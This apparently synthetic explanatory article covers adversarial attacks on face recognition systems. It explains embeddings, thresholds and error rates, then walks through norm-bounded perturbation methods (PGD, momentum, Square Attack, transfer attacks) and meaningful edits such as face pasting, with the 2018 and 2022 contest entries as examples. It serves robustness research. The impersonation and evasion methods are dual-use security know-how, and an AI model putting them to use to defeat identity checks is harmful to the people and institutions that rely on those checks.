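# Meaningful Image Edits and Norm-Bounded Perturbations as Attacks on Face Recognition

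## How does a face recognition system put a name to a picture?

Face recognition software works out who a person is, or checks that they are who they claim to be, from a picture of their face. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it to approve payments, and border agencies use it to check travellers. Current systems rely on a neural network that turns a face into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the lists from other pictures. Researchers have known since 2014 that deliberately altering a picture can make a neural network misread it, and face recognition networks have the same weakness.

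The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSec), a public contest held in 2022, gave contestants photographs of ten celebrities and internet-only access to a face recognition model. They had to make nine altered versions of each photograph, each of which the model would mistake for a different one of the other celebrities. That made 90 pictures in total, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), a report by one of the organisers.

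An attacker may want the model to give a photograph of one celebrity, A, the name of another, B. A's photograph is the source image and B is the target identity. In *Face Pasting Attack*, Bunzel and Graner (2022) visibly pasted B's face into A's photograph. Another contestant, Jérôme Rony, used no part of B's photograph and changed A's pixels by a pattern of noise computed to mislead the network. *MLSec 2022* (2022), by Adversa AI, the company that built the model, gives both entries a confidence score above 89.98 out of 90. This score is the sum, over 90 pictures, of the probability from 0 to 1 that the model assigned to the target's name. Since each picture can contribute at most 1, every picture must have scored above 0.98, which means that both methods made the model name B for every choice of A and B.

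### From a picture to a list of numbers

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes the usual steps in order: capture, detection and alignment, embedding, comparison, and decision. Its example is a surveillance image of about two million pixel values.

First, a separate network called a detector (RetinaFace and MTCNN are common ones) finds the faces in the image. It draws a box around each and marks a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates, scales and shifts the face until those landmarks sit at standard positions in a small square. In *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system that looks for missing people, the square measures 112 by 112 pixels. The recognition network receives only the part of the image inside the square.

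That network converts the square into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in many current systems) that stands for the face in every later step. Engineers train it on photographs of known people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give nearby embeddings and pictures of different people give distant ones. Reducing two million values to 512 is a reduction of roughly 4,000 to 1. (*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* attributes that ratio to the last step alone, but that step reduces 12,544 pixels to 512 numbers, only about 25 to 1.) Many different pictures must therefore have nearly the same embedding. Designers want this when the pictures show one person in different light, but an attacker hopes to exploit it.

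The preparatory steps, detection and alignment, can substantially improve accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a result for FaceNet, an early embedding network, whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% once its developers added alignment. This cut the error rate by about two thirds, from 1.13% to 0.37%. *CipherFace* (2025) repeats a larger claim, that detection contributes up to 42% of a system's performance and alignment another 6%. The FaceNet figure is more useful because it is hard to say what "performance" means in that claim.

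### Comparing two embeddings

Most systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity. Treat each embedding as an arrow from the origin. The cosine similarity of two arrows *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only their direction affects the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

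Suppose an embedding had three numbers instead of 512. A stored photograph of B gives (2, 1, 2), a new photograph of B gives (2, 2, 1), and a photograph of a stranger gives (1, −2, 2). All three vectors have length 3, so we divide each dot product by 3 × 3 = 9. Compared with the stored photograph, the new photograph of B scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89, and the photograph of the stranger scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44.

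Whether a score of 0.44 counts as a match depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system accepts two faces as the same person. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, uses a threshold of 0.35, which its developers adjusted by experiment, and would accept the stranger as B. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses 0.72 and would reject the stranger. Both systems run ArcFace, a standard embedding network, and use the cosine formula. A similarity score from one system therefore means little without that system's threshold, and "the attack reached a similarity of 0.5" could describe a success or a failure.

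Some papers use distance instead of similarity. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, and accepts a pair when the distance falls below the threshold. This is equivalent to requiring a minimum similarity, but a stricter threshold is a lower number.

### Two ways of being wrong

Every threshold trades one kind of error for another. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. To measure it at a threshold *t*, testers take a large set *P* of pairs of pictures in which the two people differ, and count:

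$$\mathrm{FMR}(t) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } P \text{ with } S > t}{\text{number of pairs in } P}$$

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on the tests that NIST, the US standards agency, runs on commercial algorithms. A roughly middling entry had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001. With the threshold set to accept one in a million pairs of pictures of different people, the algorithm rejected about one in ninety pairs of the same person.

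Measuring a rate that small takes millions of pairs. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold using 200 pairs, some of the same person and some of different people, which is too few to distinguish an FMR of one in a thousand from one in a million.

The FMR is also the baseline for attacks. Paik and colleagues describe the "zero-effort impostor", the term in biometric standards for someone who makes no attempt at disguise and presents a face that isn't the enrolled one. By definition, the system accepts this person at a rate of about the FMR. A method counts as an attack only if it succeeds more often than that at the same threshold.

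### Is it B, who is it, or which of these ten?

"Face recognition" covers several tasks, and the same altered picture can succeed at one and fail at another.

Verification compares one face with one other, for example to check that the person at a gate is the person in the passport. The system stores an embedding when the user enrols, computes a new one at each attempt, and decides whether the two match. Identification searches a gallery, a collection of stored embeddings with names attached, for the face in a new picture. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, cites a NIST test against a gallery of 12 million identities. At an FMR of one in a million, a single search of that gallery would return about twelve wrong people on average, so a threshold that works well for verification may be useless for identification. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore uses separate error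 rates for identification, which depend on the size of the gallery as well as on the threshold. It also allows for searches with the threshold set to zero, which return the closest candidates, however poor the resemblance, for an investigator to review.

The person in the picture may not be in the gallery. Identification that allows for this is called open-set, and it requires a way for the system to report that no one in the gallery matches. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic work assumes the easier closed-set case, where the person is always in the gallery. It also connects false arrests to searches that returned a lookalike as the top result because the person sought was absent.

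A closed classifier is built on the easier assumption, that the person pictured is on a fixed list of names. It typically divides a total probability of 1 among those names, so a photograph of a stranger still gets one of them. The contest model behaved this way, with ten possible answers. An attack succeeded when the target identity scored highest and the altered picture scored at least 0.5 for stealthiness, the contest's measure of similarity to the source image. A confidence of 0.98 for B in such a system means that B scored far higher than the other nine, but it doesn't establish that the picture would pass for B at a border gate, where the system checks the match against a threshold rather than against other identities. Harang (2019), in a talk on attacking face recognition, warned that some published attacks work on one kind of model and not on embedding-based systems, and advised checking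 the model first. MLSec contestants couldn't do this because the organisers disclosed neither the architecture nor the training data, and a ten-way answer could have come from a classifier trained on ten names or from ten stored embeddings.

Commercial services offer several of these tasks together. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud division, lists face comparison (verification), face search in a collection that the customer builds (identification), and celebrity recognition. The last is identification over a fixed list that customers can't add to. The list contains only the people Amazon trained the service to recognise, who number well over a hundred thousand according to AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search*. According to the same page, the feature is intended to narrow a large set of images to a few that probably contain a given celebrity.

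AWS's *recognize_celebrities* lists what a query returns for each celebrity found: a name, an identifying number, web links, a match confidence in percent, and the position of the face in the picture with its landmarks. Faces that match nobody go into a separate list of unrecognised faces. That list is the main difference from the contest model, because a doctored picture can fail here by not resembling anyone closely enough. The confidence percentage also needs careful interpretation. Amazon told BuzzFeed News that confidence scores work differently in its celebrity tool and its face recognition tool, and Paik and colleagues note that providers don't publish the formula behind their scores.

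### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An impersonation attack makes the system name a specific other person chosen by the attacker. An evasion attack makes the system fail to name the person shown, regardless of whom it names instead. Papers use these terms differently. Kilany and Mahfouz call the second kind of attack "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack on a trained model, as opposed to tampering with its training data.

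In a closed classifier, successful impersonation is also evasion, because the classifier gives each picture only one name. Verification compares the picture with each person separately, so the picture can match more than one. Suppose the embeddings of A and B are at right angles, with similarity 0. A picture whose embedding lies halfway between them is at 45 degrees to each and scores 0.71 against both. At a threshold of 0.35 the picture passes as both A and B, and at 0.72 it passes as neither.

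The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs. One option is to query the system repeatedly with slightly different pictures and keep the changes that help. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker alters the picture to fool a substitute model and relies on the real one making the same mistake. Rony's noise was a transfer attack, while Bunzel and Graner used queries to tune their pasted faces.

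The contest gave attackers black-box access, but it returned a numerical score for every picture and did not limit attempts. CUJO AI counted 891,640 requests to the face recognition model. Paik and colleagues describe a more typical login, which answers only "accept" or "reject" and blocks the user after a few dozen tries at most. An attack that needs hundreds of scored queries has no obvious way to succeed against such a login, though a transfer attack might still work.

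### The crop decides which face the network sees

Most attacks aim at the embedding. *AuraMask* (2026), a tool that alters people's photographs to protect them from recognition, targets that stage and assumes that the system will compare one altered picture with one untouched one. But the embedding network receives only what the detector and the alignment software pass on, and both can go wrong. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) pointed out that recognition starts with detection, so an attack on recognition has to deal with detection first. For evasion, defeating the detector is enough, because the system can't name a face it hasn't found. Bunzel and Graner mention earlier work that attacked the detector MTCNN in this way with printed stickers on the cheeks. For impersonation, the detector must still find the face and crop a region that suits the attacker.

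Noise is sensitive to cropping and resizing. An attacker computes it for a particular crop, so if the real system cuts the face out a few pixels to the left or shrinks it to another size, the network receives different values from the ones the attacker planned. Rony dealt with this by sampling many possible crops at every step and averaging over them, so that the noise would work on whichever one the detector produced. Bunzel and Graner also tried a transfer attack with noise. They computed it on a single crop that MTCNN had found and scaled to 160 by 160 pixels, then mapped the result back onto the full photograph. The contest model gave the target identity an average confidence of 0.0037. The use of a single crop may not fully explain this result, because Rony's method differed in other ways too. A third contestant, Ryan Reeves, found that just resizing an altered image could raise the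 confidence from about 0.50 to 0.99 or more. Adversa AI doesn't explain the effect, but resizing always changes the pixels and can change the crop, so the cause is probably in the early stages of the system.

A picture with a pasted face may contain two faces, and systems handle them by rules that have nothing to do with identity. Amazon's face comparison uses the largest face in the first picture and ignores the rest, while its celebrity service reports on up to 64 faces separately. Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* says only that the contest system detected a face, cropped it and recognised it. If the detector cropped the pasted face of B, the network labelled the crop correctly as "B", and the error was in the choice of face. If the crop held a mixture of A and B, the network itself had to distinguish between them. Contestants saw two scores but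 not the crop, so they could not tell which had happened. *FACESEC* criticised robustness tests on similar grounds, because they measured whether a whole system failed but not how much each component contributed.

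## How does a norm-bounded perturbation fool a recogniser?

A norm-bounded perturbation changes the numbers that make up a picture while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a crop of 160 by 160 pixels, the size Bunzel and Graner used for their noise, has 160 × 160 × 3 = 76,800 values. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1.

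### Measuring the size of a change

Call the values of the source image *x*, those of the altered picture *x′*, and the difference between them *δ*. A norm turns *δ* into a single number. Three are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

L∞ is the largest change to any one value. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. L0 counts the values that changed, however much they changed (strictly it isn't a norm, but people call it one). Once the attacker has a norm *p* and a budget ε, any picture in this set is allowed:

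$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; 0 \le x'_i \le 1\}$$

The set of allowed perturbations is a box under L∞, so each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. Under L2 it is a ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the rest.

A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight levels per value. If the attacker changes all 76,800 values by the full eight levels, the L2 size of the change is (8/255) × √76,800, or about 8.7. But an L2 budget of 8.7 also lets the attacker turn 25 black pixels white, since that changes 75 values by 1 each and √75 is about 8.66. An L2 budget alone is therefore a poor guide to what a viewer would notice, because it allows both a faint grain over the whole picture and a small white square.

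An L0 budget suits attacks that cover a small area with any pattern. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes one such attack, a physical patch whose colours can differ from the skin under it by any amount.

### Following the gradient

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let *f* be the network that produces embeddings, *S* the cosine similarity, and *t* a photograph of the target identity. For impersonation, the attacker looks for the picture in the allowed set that makes *S*(*f*(*x′*), *f*(*t*)) as high as possible, and proceeds as follows:

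1. Start at the source image, or at a random picture in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the similarity with respect to each value. Backpropagation, the procedure that engineers use to train networks, yields all 76,800 slopes in one backward pass.
3. Move each value by a small step α, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. If the picture has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the "projection". For L∞ it just means clipping each value.
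5. Go back to step 2.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_k} S(f(x'_k), f(t)))\big)$$

For evasion, the attacker replaces *t* with the source image and subtracts the step, which lowers the altered picture's similarity to the original. The random start is needed because an unaltered picture has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, which is the maximum, so every slope there is zero and gives no direction for the first step.

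Attackers repeat the step because the slopes are accurate only near the current picture. In *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, Zhang and Sun (2025) put the usual number of repetitions at 20 to 200.

But why should eight levels out of 255 matter at all? For a small change, the similarity moves by roughly the sum of each slope *g* times the change to that value. Under an L∞ budget the best choice is to move every value by ε in the direction of its slope, which gives

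$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Suppose every slope is 0.0002 in size, an invented figure, with some slopes positive and some negative. Changing one value by eight levels then shifts the similarity by about 0.000006. Changing all 76,800 values by eight levels, each in the direction that raises the similarity, shifts it by 0.48. That is enough to lift two strangers with a similarity of 0 well past the threshold of 0.35 that City Sentinel uses. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the similarity by only about 0.0017, smaller by a factor of √76,800, or 277, because its increases and decreases nearly cancel. This is why a network can recognise a face in a grainy photograph and still fail on a computed pattern no stronger than the grain.

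Zhang and Sun discuss a guarantee that uses the same sum. If *K* is the largest value of the sum of absolute slopes in the allowed set, then no L∞ attack can move the score by more than *K* times ε. Computing *K* exactly is intractable in general, even for a network with two layers, so testers run attacks like PGD and count successes. A success proves that a fooling picture exists within the budget, but an attack can also fail when such a picture exists.

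### Borrowing another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on the substitute model. Networks trained to tell people apart tend to share some sensitivities, but each also has its own, and PGD exploits both kinds. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested untargeted PGD attacks, in which the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives. They succeeded against the known model between 26.4% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the noise limit, and much less often against a different model at every limit.

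Most transfer methods try to stop the noise from fitting one model too closely. The simplest is an ensemble, which adds up the losses of several substitute models so that the noise has to work on all of them. *Adv-TGD* (2026) follows a now-common protocol, computing the attack on three substitutes and testing it on a fourth network, though its attack uses an image generator and isn't norm-bounded. It also reports the success rate of unaltered pictures as a control. On one set of celebrity photographs, this was 0.8% for FaceNet and 13.6% for another network, so a transfer rate of 15% would be a large improvement on the control for FaceNet but barely above it for the other network.

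Attackers can also randomly crop, resize, blur or rotate the picture before each gradient computation, which favours noise that survives such changes. Another standard addition is momentum, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones so that an unusual gradient at one step doesn't misdirect the search. The attack with momentum is often called the momentum iterative method (MIM).

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, vary the substitute model instead. They train one copy of a network from its published parameters and another from random ones, saving versions of both during training to use as substitutes. They then adjust each substitute's internal signals to make the attack harder, on the theory that noise which overcomes a resistant substitute will generalise better. They report better transfer than earlier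 methods.

RobFR, a 2020 benchmark, was an early attempt to test such attacks on face recognition systematically. It covered evasion and impersonation, L2 and L∞ budgets, and white-box and black-box access. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, credit it with showing that MIM often succeeds against face verification in both white-box and black-box settings. This is in slight tension with the large transfer gaps for PGD in 2025, but MIM uses momentum specifically to narrow such gaps, and the models and budgets differ.

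Zhang and Sun offer indirect evidence that transfer is fairly regular. They altered 6,000 pairs of faces using one recogniser, then selected a small subset of the results that best reproduced how five other recognisers ranked under PGD. Across all the recognisers, scores on these images had a correlation of 0.92 with PGD results for L∞ noise and 0.97 for L2. However, only three recognisers played no part in building the set, and a correlation across three could be due to chance. A high correlation also shows only that the images rank models in about the same order as PGD does, and they could still succeed much less often.

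A popular explanation for poor transfer is that more iterations overfit the noise to the substitute model. *StyleAT* (2026) tests this idea on a semantic attack called DiffPrivate. Its transfer score is the success rate on other models divided by the success rate on the attacked one, averaged over the other models in a group of seven. Running DiffPrivate for more iterations didn't lower the score, but noise may behave differently. The ratio can also mislead. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time on the attacked model and 15% on the others scores 0.75, while one with rates of 90% and 30% scores 0.33 even though it fools the other models twice as often.

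The physical patch mentioned above was optimised against ArcFace but, oddly, FaceNet made more errors when the patch was tried on it with ten people. Indoors, ArcFace misidentified 63.4% of video frames and FaceNet 92.0%. Outdoors, the figures were 65.5% and 96.0%. The difference is probably due partly to FaceNet itself, but measuring how much would require each model's error rate without the patch.

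### Asking the real system

The most direct query attack estimates the gradient. The attacker records the score with one pixel value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then takes the difference. This takes two queries per value, so a full gradient for a 112 by 112 colour picture requires 75,264 queries. Practical methods reduce this number by changing many values at once.

Square Attack uses no gradients. At each step, the attacker picks a random square in the picture and shifts the values inside it by the full budget ε, up or down at random. If the score improves, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Using the whole budget from the start is sensible under L∞, because the norm allows every value to change by up to ε. In its developers' tests on ordinary image classifiers, Square Attack needed between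 a half and a seventh as many queries as the best recent L∞ alternative.

Large steps are also less affected by rounding. Online services usually accept only images with whole-number pixel values, so fractional changes are lost. In *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2020) tested NES, a query method that relies on fractional changes. On small pictures of everyday objects, it succeeded 8.74% of the time with rounding and a strict limit on visible change, and 100% of the time with neither. At a budget of 8/255, Square Attack's shifts in pixel value are already whole numbers, so rounding doesn't alter them.

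### The 2018 contest

A contest at the Machines Can See conference in Moscow in June 2018 (MCS 2018) allowed both transfer and query attacks. Contestants received 1,000 pairs of people, with five photographs of each person, and had to alter the source person's photographs so that a black-box face recogniser would rate them as similar to the target's. The altered photographs had to score at least 0.95 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, when compared to the originals. The attacks were therefore not strictly norm-bounded, though they added the same kind of noise.

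The contest scored entries by the average distance between the embedding of the altered picture and the centre of the target's embeddings. Embeddings of unrelated people were about 1.414 apart, and those of the same person 0.903 on average. Gragnaniello and colleagues won with a query attack that reduced the distance to 0.928, so the altered pictures were about as close to the target as the target's own photographs are to one another.

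Milton (2018), in *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method*, used a transfer attack with momentum and varied inputs. He trained a substitute model on a million faces that the organisers supplied. He scored 1.404 against a baseline of 1.407, so his pictures had hardly moved towards the target, yet he finished 14th of 132 teams. Milton had entered late and had only two graphics cards, so his score isn't the best that transfer could have done in 2018. The winners had an unusual advantage because the system returned the whole 512-number embedding for each query, which is far more informative than a single score.

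Gragnaniello and colleagues later built a replica of the contest system and compared several methods on it. They counted an attack as a success if the distance fell below 1.0 or, under a stricter criterion, below 0.9.

| Method | Access | Success at 1.0 | Success at 0.9 | Average queries at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | White-box | 84.6% | 62.8% | – |
| Value-by-value gradient estimate | Queries | 81.7% | 56.9% | 454,743 |
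| NAttack | Queries | 64.1% | 35.2% | 17,798 |
| Winning method of 2018 | Queries | 66.7% | 39.9% | 11,883 |
| Improved version of it | Queries | 95.8% | 83.5% | 13,400 |

The query counts cover successful attacks only, which flatters the methods that often failed.

The improved query attack beat the white-box attack, which had full access to the network, because of the SSIM limit. The query attack changed edges and textures, where changes lower SSIM only slightly, while the white-box attack did not account for SSIM until it reached the limit. When the researchers switched to a looser limit on average pixel change, the white-box attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time and no method fell below 90%. These success rates therefore depend on the choice of limit at least as much as on what the attacker can see. Even the improved attack's 13,400 queries is still far more than an ordinary login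 allows.

### When the system crops the face differently

Croft and colleagues gave the attacker the real recognition network, ArcFace, and changed only the steps before it, whereas transfer studies usually swap one network for another and give both the same neatly cropped faces. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, seven face detectors and four resizing methods. They tested three evasion attacks: MIM, LowKey (which adds blurring and a penalty for visible change) and TIP-IM (which steers the noise with other people's faces). The stated L∞ budgets were 8 levels for MIM and LowKey and 12 for TIP-IM.

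When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. Different detectors gave very different results, as these success rates for LowKey show:

| Attacker's detector | System: MTCNN | System: RetinaFace | System: Dlib | System: CenterFace | System: OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| OpenCV | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
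| CenterFace | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

MTCNN and RetinaFace draw similar boxes, and noise made for one works on the other. CenterFace draws quite different ones, but Croft and colleagues found that the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much attack strength CenterFace noise lost.

Some of the rest probably comes from the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set for each system at an FMR of 5%. LowKey noise made with MTCNN left an average similarity to the original photograph of 0.56 in the Dlib system and 0.39 in the OpenCV system, yet evasion succeeded more often in the Dlib system. Its threshold must have been higher, and a system with a high threshold may also reject many unaltered photographs, but the paper doesn't give that rate. An FMR of 5% is also very lax for a security system. A stricter threshold would make evasion easier, since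 the system would require a closer match before identifying anyone.

The system's choice of resizing method mattered much less. LowKey's similarity scores stayed between −0.59 and −0.45 whichever methods the attacker and the system used. The other two attacks did worse when the attacker computed the noise with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the rest. TIP-IM noise made this way left a similarity of 0.25 to 0.29, compared with −0.02 to 0.04 for the other methods. For MIM, the similarity was 0.99 when the system used any other method. Croft and colleagues don't discuss this failure. A plausible cause is that the attack altered only the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing keeps, and the other methods averaged those changes away with neighbouring pixels. But the similarity was still 0.87 when the system also used nearest-neighbour resizing,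 so this can't be the only cause.

Most of these tests reused the crop from the unaltered photograph. A real system would run its detector on the altered one, where the noise slightly shifts the face box. When MTCNN cropped both versions, the two boxes overlapped by 93% to 94%, and that small shift raised the similarity for LowKey from −0.58 to −0.30 and for MIM from −0.16 to 0.00. The attacks therefore lose some strength even when the attacker knows every component of the system.

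Croft and colleagues propose a remedy similar to what Rony did in 2022. At each step they average the loss over nine versions of the preprocessing, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. For noise made with MTCNN and tested on the OpenCV system, this raised LowKey's success from 0.66 to 0.90 and MIM's from 0.69 to 0.89. But they drew the five detectors from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the attack was probably optimised on some of the systems used to test it. A detector from outside the library would be a harder test.

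The paper's reported noise strength also doesn't match its stated budgets. It gives an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which means a typical change of around 60 levels per value. A budget of 8 levels can't produce a ratio below 30 decibels, and a budget of 12 can't produce one below about 26. Either Croft and colleagues computed the ratio on some other scale, or their noise was far stronger than the stated budgets. If it was stronger, noise kept to 8 levels would presumably survive a change of detector less well than the table suggests.

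## How does a meaningful edit differ from a norm-bounded perturbation?

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker can change each pixel separately, but only by a small amount. In a meaningful edit, the attacker chooses an operation that a person could describe, such as pasting in a face or narrowing a nose, and the pixel values change by however much the operation requires.

### Six kinds of edit

Three common edits use material from a photograph of the target identity. Pasting puts part of that photograph onto the source image at a chosen position, scale, rotation and opacity. A face swap replaces the whole source face with the target's and matches it to the pose and lighting of the source image, usually with a neural network. A morph blends the two faces into one that resembles both people.

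Other edits take nothing from the target's photograph, though the attacker may still use it to guide the edit. An attribute change alters a trait such as hair colour, age or make-up. A geometric warp moves facial features. A worn object, such as the printed spectacle frames in a well-known early attack, covers part of the face or head. These categories can overlap. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) adds beards, marks and make-up, some of which an attacker could wear. *Amora* (2019) calls its method a "morphing attack", although it warps one person's face without blending in anyone else's.

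### An edit as a function of a few numbers

Any of these edits can be written as a function *x′* = *T*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the source image and *θ* is a short list of settings. For pasting, let *t* be a photograph of the target identity:

$$x' = (1 - m_\theta) \odot x + m_\theta \odot R_\theta(t)$$

*R* shifts, scales and rotates the target's photograph. The mask *m* has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the source image is unchanged; where it is 1, the pasted face replaces the source image; and where it is 0.5, the result is the average of the two.

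In the version that Bunzel and Graner used in the 2022 contest, *θ* has seven numbers. Two give the position, two the horizontal and vertical scale (60% to 180%), and one the rotation (−40° to 40°). The last two shape the mask. Bunzel and Graner drew a mask *M* by hand for each of the ten faces, highlighting the regions that they thought a recogniser would rely on, and then computed

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(M - b)}}$$

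Raising *b* shrinks the visible part of the face, and raising *w* sharpens its edge. In a second version, a segmentation network drew the mask and one number set how much to blur it, for six settings in all.

With so few settings, the search needs far fewer queries. At two queries per number, estimating a gradient takes 14 queries for seven settings and 153,600 for the pixel values of a 160 by 160 picture. Bunzel and Graner searched without gradients, using 50 queries on initial settings and another 150 on Bayesian optimisation. In this method, a statistical model predicts the scores of untried settings from those already tried, and the predictions are used to choose which settings to try next. This works well for a handful of settings but not for tens of thousands.

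However, adjusting seven numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. If none of those fools the system, a better search won't help. Pasting largely avoids this problem because *t* is already a picture of the target. The attacker copies B's eyes and mouth from it and only has to decide where to put them. An edit without *t* has to produce a resemblance to B by other means, so it is probably better suited to evasion than to impersonation.

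### How the kinds compare

| Kind | What the attacker must limit | What a viewer notices | Gradients | Another person's features | What a guarantee could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded perturbation | Size of the pixel change | Little or nothing at a small budget | Needed, unless the attacker can make many queries | No | Every picture within ε |
| Pasting | Position, scale, rotation, opacity | A second face, or a mixed one | Not needed | Yes | A range of settings for given photographs |
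| Face swap | Choice of photograph and swapping network | A different person, perhaps with flaws at the edges | Not needed | Yes | The swaps that someone has tested |
| Morph | Share of each face | A face that resembles both people | Not needed | Yes | A range of shares for given photographs |
| Attribute change | Which attribute, and how far | Different hair, age or make-up | Optional | Usually not | A range of settings in one editing program |
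| Geometric warp | How far each feature moves | Slightly different proportions, if anything | Optional | No | A range of movements |
| Worn object | Size, shape and place | The object | Optional | No | Any pattern within a fixed area |

Attacks that use meaningful edits differ in how much access to the model they need. According to *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, the printed spectacle frames required white-box access, while the added features in the paper's own attack require only the predicted name and score.

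Robustness is harder to guarantee against meaningful edits than against norm-bounded perturbations. For the latter, researchers have built certified defences, which come with a proof that no picture within the budget changes the answer. For an edit, a tester could try to get a similar guarantee by checking a grid of settings. Twenty values of opacity take 20 checks, but twenty values for each of seven settings take 1.28 billion, and the tester still has to show that the answer doesn't change between the grid points. Even a complete proof for pasting would not cover face swaps. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that fake eyeglasses and stickers are hard to specify mathematically, so for worn objects even defining the settings is difficult.

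Viewers may still notice an edit that has only a few settings. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate photographs of objects from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half of the photographs were unaltered, and half came from six attacks that change colours or redraw the picture with an image generator. The simplest attack, which shifts all the colours together, averaged −1.06, compared with 0.92 for the real photographs in the same test. The study allowed a gap of 0.2 between real and attacked photographs, and all six attacks exceeded it, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. The test was harsh because the raters were looking for modifications and because the attacked network had been specially trained against noise, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes.

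The same paper calls an altered picture an "unrestricted adversarial example" if people give it the same label as the original, the network gives it a different one, and people's ratings of how modified it looks stay within a set tolerance. A visibly pasted face fails the last condition, and if viewers would identify the result as B, it also fails the first. Many of the winning pictures of 2022 therefore weren't adversarial examples by this definition, even though the system gave the answer the attacker wanted.

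### A half-transparent face, measured by norms

Suppose a pasted face covers a fifth of the 160 by 160 picture, or 15,360 of its 76,800 values, and the two photographs differ by 0.2 in each of those values. At half opacity, each value changes by 0.1, or about 25/255. The L2 norm of the change is 0.1 × √15,360, or about 12.4.

The pasted face exceeds the L∞ limit of 8/255 by a factor of three but the L2 limit of 8.7 by only about 40%, because it leaves four fifths of the picture unchanged. Reducing its opacity to 35% brings it within the L2 limit, and reducing it to 15% brings it within both. At 15% opacity, the paste is also a norm-bounded perturbation, so the two categories overlap.

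Real faces differ more in some places than in others. If a dark eyebrow overlaps bright skin and the values differ by 0.8, the opacity has to be below 4% to satisfy the L∞ limit.

### A one-pixel shift

A change with a large norm isn't necessarily visible. Suppose dark hair with a value of 0.2 meets a bright wall with a value of 0.8 along a vertical edge the full height of the picture. Shifting the picture one pixel sideways changes a column of 160 pixels, or 480 values, by 0.6 each. The L∞ size is 153/255, 19 times the usual limit, and the L2 size is 0.6 × √480, or about 13.1. This edge alone produces a larger L2 change than the half-transparent face, but no viewer would notice the shift.

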